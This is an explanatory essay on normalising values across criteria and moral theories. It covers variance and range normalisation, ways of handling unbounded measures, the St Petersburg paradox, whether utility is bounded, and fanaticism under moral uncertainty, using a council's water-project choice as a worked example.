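When only two options are available, a narrow rule gives 1 to the better option on each theory and 0 to the worse one, however large the gap between them. The option with more credence behind it then wins. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, so the choices form a circle. If X, Y and Z were the only possible options, a broad rule would use the numbers in the table for every pair, since the three theories already have the same range and variance. The expected values would be 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, which can't produce a circle.

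A broad rule also allows a decision to matter more on one theory than on another, whereas a narrow rule treats the stakes as equal in every decision. For example, whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend variance normalisation with much the same arguments, but tentatively choose the narrow version. Two of the three also wrote the paper that prefers the broad version. One practical reason for their choice is that people can compare the few options in front of them without knowing where each stands among all conceivable options, which nobody knows. They also apply the rule only to theories that have no true common scale. There is no fact about which of these theories has more at stake, so the narrow version cannot misrepresent it. They accept that, under the narrow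 version, removing a losing option can change the winner, as withdrawing project E does for the council.

But the narrow version weakens their case against the range. At the door, Sophie can either lie or tell the truth. With two options, narrow range normalisation gives 1 to the better option on each theory and 0 to the worse, so lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. The trouble arises only when the scale includes ten billion lives of agony, which is not one of her options. MacAskill and colleagues compare the broad forms of the rules on such cases, then recommend the narrow form.

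### Which options count, and for how much?

Any rule based on spread also needs a way to count options. MacAskill and colleagues show why with two theories. One values four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 4, 4 and 22, so both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If the last option can be carried out in two morally equivalent ways and someone lists them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. To make them equal again, the second theory's values have to shrink by about 5 per cent relative to the first's. The range of each theory's values doesn't change, just as duplicate options left the range of people's utilities unchanged.

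Their solution is a probability measure, which gives every option a weight such that the weights add up to 1. The variance becomes

*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *m*)² + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub> − *m*)²,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is an option's weight and *m* is the weighted mean. If each of the four options has a weight of 1/4, the two versions of the last one can have 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54. Weights also make it possible to normalise many unbounded theories, which have no best or worst option for range normalisation to use, although on some weightings the variance is infinite.

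Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose taking the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would give to options before seeing any evidence. They reject current probabilities because the scale would then shift whenever the person learned something or made a choice. With a shifting scale, someone could choose an option knowing they would then wish they had chosen differently.

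If the council gives some weight to each of A, B and C and none to any other project, C wins whatever the weights are. If E also gets a small weight and the other three share the rest equally, A overtakes C once E's weight passes about 1 per cent. Equalising the spread therefore reduces the influence of an unlikely option, whereas equalising the range counts it in full, but even a small weight on that option can still change the winner.

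Sophie's case is even more sensitive. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids one option in ten. If forbidden options count as 0 and permitted ones as 1, its standard deviation is 0.3. A lie then loses 1/0.3, or 3.33 standard deviations, and at 1 per cent credence the expected loss is 0.033. If the standard deviation of the utilitarian values is 50 lives, saving four people has an expected gain of 0.99 × 4/50 = 0.079, so she should lie. But if one option in a million gains or loses ten billion lives, the standard deviation is at least ten million lives. The expected gain falls to about 0.0000004, and she should tell the truth. So variance normalisation tells her to lie, as its defenders want, only if the prior makes such enormous outcomes extraordinarily rare.

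Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on what their priors once were. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure has no independent justification. He thinks it solves the problem when someone divides an option in two, but not when a new option appears that is exactly as good as an old one on every theory. The new option brings its own prior weight, so the variance can still change.

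Aggregating people's utilities also raises the question of whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs already has to settle on one set of probabilities.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson's main objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose someone has a credence of one half in each of two theories, K and L. A new argument will soon raise their credence in one of the theories to 0.6, and it is equally likely to favour either. They will then choose between a compromise and a partisan option, which is best on the favoured theory and bad on the other.

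| | K favoured: partisan | K favoured: compromise | L favoured: partisan | L favoured: compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on K | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Value on L | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Each decision has two options, so narrow variance normalisation again selects the one preferred by the theory with more credence. That is the partisan option, by 0.6 to 0.4, whichever theory the argument favours. Before the argument appears, the probability that it will favour K if K is true is 0.6, because that is what makes it evidence for K. The expected value of this plan on theory K is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas choosing the compromise in either case has a value of 4. By symmetry, the figures on theory L are the same. A person who uses variance normalisation therefore follows a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories, and this conclusion doesn't rely on comparing K's units with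 L's.

Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate random event determines the options, because it may seem odd for them to depend on which theory the argument favours. If credence rises to 0.6 in this version, the plan that narrow normalisation prescribes has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, while always compromising gives 6. Narrow range normalisation fails in the same way, as does following the theory with the most credence.

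One solution is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring the new moral argument when it arrives. Another solution is to set the scale by all the plans that were available at the start. This leads to the compromise, but it makes each choice depend on options that are no longer available. Setting the scale by all possible options fails for some unbounded theories, because their variance is undefined.

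The sequential objection does not apply to the broad version with a fixed prior, because the exchange rate between K and L is the same in both decisions. If one unit on K is worth one on L, as the table implies, the partisan option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 each time, so the person chooses the compromise. Any other constant rate would also keep the person from choosing a plan that is worse on every theory. Gustafsson doubts that there is a non-arbitrary rate between moral theories, but he concludes that maximising expected moral value at a constant, arbitrary rate may still be the best approach available.

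## What can be done when a measure has no upper limit?

Range normalisation needs a best value to set at 1, but the number of people with a water supply has no upper limit. Choosing a high value as the best lets forest decide the ranking, as the council found when it treated 5,000 people as excellent. If zero people is the worst value and a million the best, A scores 0.9 for forest plus 0.001 for people, a total of 0.901, while C scores 0.601 and B scores 0.201. Forest now swamps the number of people, which is the reverse of the original problem.

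Choosing a smaller maximum doesn't help. Dividing the number of people by a maximum of *M* makes the whole forest count as much as *M* people. B or C can win only if *M* is below about 667, but *M* has to be at least 1,400 because B supplies that many people. A therefore wins under every maximum that covers the listed projects, and the higher the maximum, the closer the number of people comes to being only a tie-breaker.

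Several other methods can bring an unbounded measure into a weighted sum.

| Method | Is the result bounded? | Is the order kept? | Are the relative sizes of differences kept? | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Yes | Up to the cap | Up to the cap | The cap |
| Divide by the best attainable gain | Only over attainable options | Yes | Yes | What counts as attainable, and the starting point |
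| Divide by the spread | No | Yes | Yes | A probability distribution |
| Saturating function | Yes | Yes | No | The curve and its zero |
| Ranks or percentiles | Yes | Yes | No | The comparison group |

### Caps and winsorising

A cap replaces every value above some limit with the limit itself. If the council caps the measure at 5,000 people, a project that supplies 50,000 gets the same score on this measure as one that supplies 5,000, and the smaller project ranks higher overall if it keeps one more tree. The council also still has to decide what to divide the capped numbers by, and that choice sets the exchange rate between the two measures.

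Winsorising uses the data to set the cap. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes it as giving outliers the next highest or lowest score, so that they don't become "unintended benchmarks". In the council's table, the regional dam's 41,000 people would become 1,400, the range would return to 400, and C would win again with 1.071.

The guide suggests considering this treatment when an indicator's skewness (lopsidedness) is above 2 and its kurtosis (how extreme its outliers are) is above 3.5, or when its kurtosis alone is above 10. These thresholds suit indices that cover dozens of countries. The council can't use them because four numbers never have a skewness above 2 or a kurtosis of 10 or more, however large the dam is.

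Winsorising makes sense if the 41,000 is a typing error. If the figure is correct, winsorising gives the dam the same score as B for people supplied, even though the dam would supply 29 times as many, and the council discards the main reason for building it.

### The best attainable value

A measure can be unbounded even though the people making a decision can achieve only so much. The council's budget limits how many people it can supply, whatever the measure allows. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed several normalisations based on this idea, for someone who is unsure which of several utility functions to maximise. His max-mean rule, which resembles Sepielli's suggestion, divides each function by

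(value of the best policy) − (expected value of a random policy),

where a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation. Each function then has the same distance to travel from a random result to its ideal one.

For the council, a policy is a choice of project. Forest has a maximum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.567, and people a maximum of 1,400 and a mean of 1,200. The gaps between maximum and mean are 0.333 and 200, so the whole forest is worth 600 people and C wins. But including project E, which has no chance of winning, lowers the mean for people far more than the mean for forest. The whole forest is then worth 1,059 people, and A wins.

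Armstrong drops the random policy in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* because it is poorly defined. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether to count two options or twenty-one. A random policy also includes options, like E, that no function under consideration would recommend.

He replaces it with a random dictator, an imaginary procedure that picks one of the functions by lot and follows the policy that is best for that function. The rule divides each function by

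(value of its own best policy) − (its expected value under the random dictator).

With equal weights, the council's random dictator picks A half the time, for the forest, and B half the time, for the people. The expected result is a forest share of 0.55 and 1,200 people. The gaps are 0.35 and 200, so the whole forest is worth 571 people, the same as under range normalisation. Unlike range normalisation, this rule gives the same rate after someone adds E or F, because neither project is best on any measure. Adding duplicate options doesn't change the rate either.

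A reader of Armstrong's post worried that a random dictator never picks an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that the dictator is used only to set the scale. Suppose each of *n* functions assigns 1 to its own top option, 0.5 to a shared compromise and 0 to everything else. The normalised sum then favours the compromise whenever *n* is more than 2, because the compromise scores *n*/2 and each top option scores 1.

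Armstrong found a more serious defect when the weights are unequal. If the council gives forest a weight of 0.8 and people a weight of 0.2, the random dictator picks A 80 per cent of the time, so the average result for forest is close to the best one. The gap for forest shrinks to 0.14 and the gap for people grows to 320. Forest therefore gains from a smaller divisor as well as a larger weight, and the whole forest becomes worth 9,143 people. That is 16 times the rate with equal weights, although the weights are only four to one. Armstrong says he isn't sure how much this matters, and that the obvious repairs create new problems.

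The result also depends on what counts as attainable. If the council thinks it might win a national grant for the dam, the best attainable number of people rises from 1,400 to 41,000 and the rate jumps to about 57,000 people, as it did under range normalisation.

A critic in a forum discussion raised the same objection to a related rule of Armstrong's, which uses the gap between the best and worst results a person could cause. Suppose one theory values happiness in proportion to its amount. A realistic policy might devote one person's share of the universe's resources, about an eight-billionth, to producing happiness. An ideal policy might devote all of them, which makes the gap eight billion times wider. For a theory with steeply diminishing returns, the ideal policy might be only 2 or 100 times better than the realistic one. Measuring the gap with the ideal policy instead of the realistic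 one can therefore change the relative weight of the two theories by a factor of billions.

New information causes a similar problem. Another commenter asked about someone who normalises total utilitarianism, the theory that adds up everyone's well-being, before knowing how large the universe is. They would then devote almost all their efforts to the theory if the universe turned out much larger than expected, and almost none if it turned out much smaller. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible size, but that gives the theory less weight in large universes and more in small ones, and he left the question open.

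### Dividing by the spread of a heavy-tailed measure

Variance normalisation needs no maximum, but it does need a finite variance, which quantities with rare but enormous values may lack. The standard model of such quantities is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds *x* is

(*m*/*x*)<sup>α</sup> for every *x* above the minimum *m*.

The tail index α determines how quickly large values become rare. The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less.

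Any actual list of numbers has a finite standard deviation, which hides the problem, but the standard deviation keeps growing as the list gets longer. The largest of *N* values is typically about *m* × *N*<sup>1/α</sup>, the value that one in *N* exceeds. With an index of 1.5, a thousand times more data multiplies the typical maximum by 1,000<sup>2/3</sup>, or 100. The few largest values make up most of the sum of squares, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to *N*<sup>1/α</sup>/√*N*. A thousand times more data multiplies it by 1,000<sup>1/6</sup>, or about 3.

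If the number of people supplied by water projects followed this distribution, a council would give that number less weight simply because its database was larger. The weight would fall about 100-fold under range normalisation and about threefold under variance normalisation. The mean absolute deviation from the median converges as the database grows if α is above 1, though slowly. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles converges for any α, and is about 1.3 times the minimum when α is 1.5.

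Dividing an unbounded measure by any of these measures of spread leaves it unbounded. If 571 people count as much as the whole forest, the dam's advantage over B counts as much as 69 whole forests. A council that rejects this conclusion disagrees with using a constant exchange rate, and the rate would still be constant with a better measure of spread.

### Saturating functions

A saturating function can normalise a measure that has no upper limit. A simple one is *x*/(*x* + *k*), which is 0 when *x* is 0, 0.5 when *x* equals *k*, and approaches 1 as *x* grows. Each additional unit raises the score by less than the one before. The function keeps the order of the values, so a value of 41,000 people always scores higher than one of 1,400, but the two scores can never differ by more than 1.

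The constant *k* is an implicit weight. One extra person adds about *k*/(*x* + *k*)<sup>2</sup> to the score, so the whole forest is worth about (*x* + *k*)<sup>2</sup>/*k* people. The last column of the table gives this rate for small changes around 1,200 people.

| *k* | A's score for people | B's score for people | Difference | People worth the whole forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.024 | 16,900 |
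| 1,200 | 0.455 | 0.538 | 0.084 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.123 | 0.032 | 12,544 |

The rate is lowest when *k* equals the current number of people, and even then it is four times that number. Whatever *k* is, the difference between A and B on people never exceeds about 0.084, while the difference on forest is 0.7, so A wins with equal weights. For people to outweigh a difference of 0.7 in forest, one project would have to supply more than 32 times as many people as the other. With *k* at 1,200, the council can make C win by raising the weight on people to between about 6.6 and 10.4, but it then has to know which exchange rate it wants.

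The zero of the scale now matters too, unlike in an ordinary weighted sum. If the official keeps *k* at 1,200 but adds the million people who already have water before applying the function, the difference between A and B falls from 0.084 to less than 0.000001. The council has to decide whether value levels off with the number of people a project supplies or with the number in the whole district who have water.

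A nonlinear function also changes choices between gambles. Suppose one scheme would certainly supply 100 people and another has an even chance of supplying 300 or nobody. In raw numbers the gamble is better, because it would supply 150 people on average. With *k* at 100, the certain scheme scores 100/200 = 0.5 and the gamble scores half of 300/400, or 0.375, so the certain scheme is better. The two are equal when *k* is 300. Someone who picks *k* to balance two measures therefore also chooses an attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing.

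This does the most harm to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which is meant to represent choices between gambles. If 100, 300 and 0 are a resident's own utilities, the resident prefers the gamble, and the saturated numbers misrepresent that preference.

People often use the logarithm for the same purpose, as the Human Development Index does with income, but it has no upper limit, although it grows slowly. Its advantage is that changing the unit only adds a constant, so the ranking is the same whether the council counts people singly or in thousands. Using natural logarithms, A scores 7.81, C 7.69 and B 7.44. The choice of base still acts as a weight, since switching to base 10 divides all the differences by 2.3. The logarithm has no lower limit either, so a project that supplied nobody would score minus infinity, however much forest it kept.

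### Ranks and percentiles

Converting values to ranks removes both units and extreme values. Suppose each project gets one point on a measure for every project it beats and half a point for every tie. A gets 2 points for forest and none for people, B gets the reverse, and C gets 1 for each. All three tie with a total of 2 points, because ranks preserve C's position between the others but not its distance from either.

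A project with no chance of winning can still affect the result. Adding E gives A and C 4 points each and B only 3.5. If the council adds the dam instead, the dam wins with 3.5 points, and it would still win if it supplied 1,401 people rather than 41,000. The European Commission's guide lists the Borda count, a rank-based voting rule, among the popular ways to combine indicators.

Percentiles compare each value with a fixed group, such as all the water projects in the country, so a new proposal to the council doesn't change the other scores. A percentile is a saturating function whose curve comes from the data. If national projects follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 500 people and an index of 1.5, A is at about the 65th percentile, B at the 79th and the dam at the 99.9th. The difference of 400 people between A and B then counts about two-thirds as much as the difference of 39,600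 between B and the dam. The larger difference counts for so little because few projects fall between B and the dam, but that is no reason to think the additional people matter less.

### Can utility be unbounded?

A saturating function can accurately describe value. Litres of water per household are a plausible case, because once a family has enough for drinking, cooking and washing, more water does it little good. But when the measure is the number of people supplied, the 1,400th person needs water as much as the first, so a curve that gives the 1,400th less weight is a modelling convenience. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether overall utility levels off, like the value of water to one household, or keeps rising, like the value of supplying more people.

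The dispute began with a gambling problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is more than any finite sum, although three players in four win $4 or less.

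Gabriel Cramer proposed a cap in 1728, writing that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million. He added that taking the square root of the winnings would also work, which makes his version of the game worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738 that used the logarithm.

The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the problem returns if the prizes are larger. If utility is the square root of money, prizes of 4, 16 and 64 have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Prizes that grow fast enough have the same effect with the logarithm and any other function that has no upper limit. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, and Kenneth Arrow agreed in 1970.

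*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) calls Menger's conclusion incorrect, and *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) explains why the ticket price matters. The expected gain in logarithmic utility is infinite if the ticket is free, but the loss of utility from paying for it also becomes infinite as the price approaches the player's whole wealth. Under logarithmic utility, the player should therefore buy only tickets that cost less than that, and Menger's prizes are so large that even the smallest leaves a substantial profit. This answers Menger's example about money, but it doesn't apply when the price isn't money and the prizes are set directly in units of utility, as in the modern version of the game.

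The standard axioms allow unbounded utilities as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia also argues that these axioms guarantee a bounded function because continuity rules out infinite utilities, but every utility in the sequence 2, 4, 8 and so on is finite, and the sequence can continue for ever. A bound follows only when the axioms also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as those of the statistician Leonard Savage do. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms so that some infinite games have no value, which allows unbounded utilities.

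### Gambles that are better than themselves

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows how unbounded utility can lead someone into a certain loss. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, plus $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 more than covers, so she goes. On arrival she learns that the stranger's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes that ticket worth $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to swap it for $116 and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the stranger's coin had shown, so she was certain to lose $50 by making the trip.

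Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a list, which may be infinite. If one option is at least as good as another given each item on the list, and better given some item, it should be better overall. Lin prefers her own ticket given any result of the stranger's game, and the stranger's ticket given any result of her own. By the principle, she should then prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

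Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function at all. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be some ordinary outcome, and suppose there is an endless series of better ones, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Each is worse than an even chance of the next one or *x*<sub>0</sub>. Now take a gamble with these probabilities:

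1/2 for *x*<sub>0</sub>, 1/4 for *x*<sub>1</sub>, 1/8 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1/16 for *x*<sub>3</sub>, …

If we replace each outcome with the even chance of *x*<sub>0</sub> or the next outcome on the list, which is better than it, half of all the probability goes to *x*<sub>0</sub>, so *x*<sub>0</sub> again has probability 1/2. Half of the old probability of *x*<sub>0</sub> goes to *x*<sub>1</sub>, which again has 1/4, and so on down the list. Every part of the gamble has improved, yet the result is the original gamble, which would have to be better than itself.

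One can avoid the problem by denying that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole. Christiano finds this unattractive, but thinks the alternatives are also bad. If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, he derives a contradiction from the weaker principle that a mixture of gambles is better than a given outcome if every gamble in it is.

Several readers replied that the problem comes from combining unbounded utilities with probabilities that fall too slowly. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least a given amount is roughly inversely proportional to that amount. This corresponds to a Pareto tail index of 1, where the mean becomes infinite. If extreme outcomes become rare faster than that, expected utility is finite. Christiano answers that in our real uncertainty, for instance about how many people the universe could hold, probabilities may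 fall as slowly as in the St Petersburg game.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps unbounded utilities and uses the hyperreals, an extended number system, to give gambles such as the St Petersburg gamble infinite values that can still be compared. A half chance of that gamble is then worth half as much as the whole gamble. This approach gives up the continuity axiom. Russell and Isaacs object that no value of this kind could be the fair price of Lin's ticket, because a sure outcome is worse than the ticket if it is no better than some finite prize, and better than the ticket if it is better than every finite prize.

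### What does a bound cost?

A bound also has awkward consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. Each further swap also multiplies the number of years by ten and cuts the probability of getting them by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

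Someone who accepts every swap is reckless, while someone who refuses even one is timid, because no increase in the prize, however large, would then make up for a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to deny that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. If people maximise expected utility, recklessness corresponds exactly to an unbounded utility function and timidity to a bounded one.

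The economist Robert Aumann argued that recklessness is absurd. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument, an unbounded function implies that, however bad the odds, some prize would justify risking a long and happy life.

Beckstead and Thomas reply with cases where timidity looks no better. Suppose 10<sup>10</sup> extra years of happy life bring someone very close to the upper limit. They can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

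| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | 10<sup>10</sup> happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Bold bet | 10<sup>80</sup> happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The bound allows almost no difference between the two results for heads, so one second of misery can make the cautious bet better.

A bound can also make faraway events relevant. If total value is already close to the bound because of wonderful lives in distant galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of poor people here would add almost nothing. The council had the same problem when the official added a million people who already had water. A bounded measure can also still favour long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia believe that their history was equally good but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the official history is true, total value is already near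 the bound, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an option that helps only a few people, and only in the unlikely case that the conspiracy was real.

These drawbacks are easier to accept if there is an independent reason for value to level off. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), in which MacAskill presents joint work with Christian Tarsney, offers variety as a reason. A world with many different kinds of wonderful lives seems better than one filled with copies of a single life, just as Michelangelo's original *David* was worth more than its thousandth replica. On this view, the value of each kind of experience levels off as similar experiences accumulate, so total value has a ceiling.

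The variety argument supports diminishing returns for near-copies. It doesn't show that returns must shrink fast enough to create a ceiling, since a logarithm, which has no upper limit, would also favour variety. MacAskill says that the aim of avoiding unwelcome conclusions motivates some of the theory's structure. His default version treats value as roughly proportional to well-being until there are a great many similar experiences, so the curve is almost straight in ordinary decisions.

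Russell and Isaacs reject the usual reasons for a bound, including the intuition that nobody should pay much for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, since people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds offered no more than those asked about saving 2,000. A bounded function does satisfy the Countable Sure Thing Principle, but so do some preferences that no bounded function can represent. For example, someone choosing between home, the park and the aquarium could consider the aquarium infinitely better than the park, meaning that any increase in the chance of visiting the aquarium outweighs any change in the chance of visiting the park. The principle does forbid an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the last.

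None of these arguments gives the council a reason to bound the number of people supplied. Its district has a finite population, so it will never face a St Petersburg gamble. A ceiling high enough to deal with gambles over galaxies would leave the curve almost straight between 1,000 and 1,400 people. A curve that levels off at around 1,200 people needs a separate justification, such as evidence that later users would gain less from the water.

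## Should a moral theory with larger stakes be allowed to dominate?

The size of the council's district limits how large its unbounded measure can become, but nothing similar limits the stakes a moral theory can assign to a choice. Someone who maximises expected choice-worthiness weights each theory's values by their credence in it and adds the results. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives the example of someone who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness, and whose credence is one third in Kant's ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism.

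| | Kant's ethics | Utilitarianism | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The person should tell the truth, even though they think it twice as likely that they ought to lie. That seems right, because a lie is a serious wrong on Kant's view and a little awkwardness hardly matters on the utilitarian one. But the result depends on the two columns having the same unit. If we multiply the utilitarian column by any number above 55, every utilitarian judgement stays the same, but the person should now lie.

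### Average and total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a change that would quadruple the population and halve average well-being. If *n* people start with an average of 1, the total rises from *n* to 2*n* and the average falls to 1/2. The change is right on the total view and wrong on the average view. To weigh the gain in the total against the loss in the average, we need an exchange rate between them.

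Suppose we match the theories on a world of *N* people. Raising everyone's well-being by 1 there raises the average by 1 and the total by *N*, so one unit on the average view counts as much as *N* units on the total view. The change then has the higher expected choice-worthiness when

credence in the total view × *n* > credence in the average view × *N*/2.

With 8 billion people alive, the choice of *N* has these effects:

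| Population on which the theories match | Credence in the total view needed to favour the change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16 billion |
| 8 billion | 1/3 |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 1 − 1.6 × 10<sup>−90</sup> |

Total utilitarianism decides nearly every real choice about population if the theories are matched on a one-person world, and average utilitarianism does if they are matched on a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard both ways of matching as partisan. Today's population has no special standing in either theory, though matching on it looks more moderate. Matching instead on the roughly one billion people alive in 1800 would lower the threshold from 1/3 to 1/17.

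Two theories can share a judgement without it fixing the exchange rate between their units. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is exactly twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism. For a 64-year-old, it is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

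### Fanaticism

A rule for moral uncertainty is fanatical if a theory with large enough stakes can determine the choice however little credence the person has in it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, prove that maximising expected choice-worthiness is fanatical to the highest degree. For example, suppose someone has credence *p* in a theory on which one option is better by *D*, and credence 1 − *p* in a theory on which the other is better by *d*. Maximising expected choice-worthiness favours the first theory's option when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which is true for any *p* above zero if *D* is large enough.

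Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a near-absolutist theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. A person has 0.0001 per cent credence in this theory and the rest in utilitarianism. The natural way to put the theories on a common scale is to assume that they agree about the value of saving a life. A lie is then as bad in expectation as losing 0.000001 × 10<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>94</sup> lives, so the person must not lie even to save everyone on Earth.

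On a fully absolutist theory, a lie is arguably infinitely wrong, and the calculation can break down. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, a person should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choice-worthiness is undefined. The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that people should have no credence, or only infinitesimal credence, in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that zero credence would mean no evidence could change the person's mind, and that even infinitesimal credence is overconfident when philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe have held absolutist views.

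MacAskill and colleagues also propose matching the theories on the badness of a lie instead of the value of a life. In their example, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie. On utilitarianism, saving them has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of -0.01. With this matching, saving lives has only infinitesimal value on absolutism, and Doug's lie does 999 times as much good on utilitarianism as it does harm on absolutism. Each way of matching gives a different version of utilitarianism, and Doug could divide his credence between the two. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that he should lie if his credence in the second version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism (with a value of -0.01 for the lie, the fraction should be 1/999). This answer is sensible, but Doug gets it only because the second version, whose stakes are infinitely larger than the first's, now determines what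 he should do.

### Why let stakes decide?

Moral theories differ in how much they imply is at stake, and ignoring this discards part of their content. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion of taking it easy. Giving the two equal influence would mean putting as much effort into bowling and drinking white Russians as into fighting famine. It seems far better to put most of it into fighting famine, because working hard loses little by Dudeism's standards, while failing to do so loses a great deal by Singer's.

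The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that people who are unsure whether value has an upper limit should mostly act as if it had none. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a limit is 50 per cent and can choose one of three prizes:

| Prize | If value is bounded | If value is unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50,000 units | nothing |
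| Large | nothing | 10 billion units |
| Long shot | nothing | a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of infinite value |

The large prize seems better than the small one. The long shot is better than the large prize, because the two differ only if value is unbounded, and in that case any chance of infinite value has infinite expected value. So the long shot is better than the small prize. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to people who would ignore very small risks, and to people who think fanaticism has only a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true.

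Comparing the small and large prizes requires a common unit. Bentham's Bulldog asks why a ceiling on value should affect the worth of a fixed amount. The question is a good one if both theories value small amounts equally, but they need not. Suppose the bounded value of an amount *x* is *Mx*/(*x* + *M*), which rises one for one with *x* at first and levels off at *M*. In a world that already contains 9*M*, an extra unit adds only 1/100 as much as the first one did. If the theories value that extra unit equally, the first unit is worth 100 times as much on the bounded theory as on the unbounded one.

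This weakens the premise but doesn't defeat the argument. The small prize would draw level only if the bounded theory's units counted 200,000 times as much as the unbounded theory's, and a larger prize on the unbounded side would then restore the result. The argument therefore works with any constant rate between the two theories, even if they disagree about small amounts. It fails if no rate exists, or if a normalisation resets the rate for each decision. For example, giving each theory the same range within the choice between the small and large prizes makes the prizes tie at equal credence, and the small prize wins if the bounded theory is more likely than not to be true.

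Bentham's Bulldog admits he couldn't construct a similar argument for letting deontology (theories built on duties) dominate theories about good outcomes. He suggests the two use units that can't be compared. If so, the argument applies only to theories that already share a scale.

A finite prize above 10<sup>110</sup> units would also make the long shot better than the large prize, so the prize need not be infinite. Including infinite prizes causes a problem for the argument, because infinite losses then deserve some credence too, and the expected values may be undefined.

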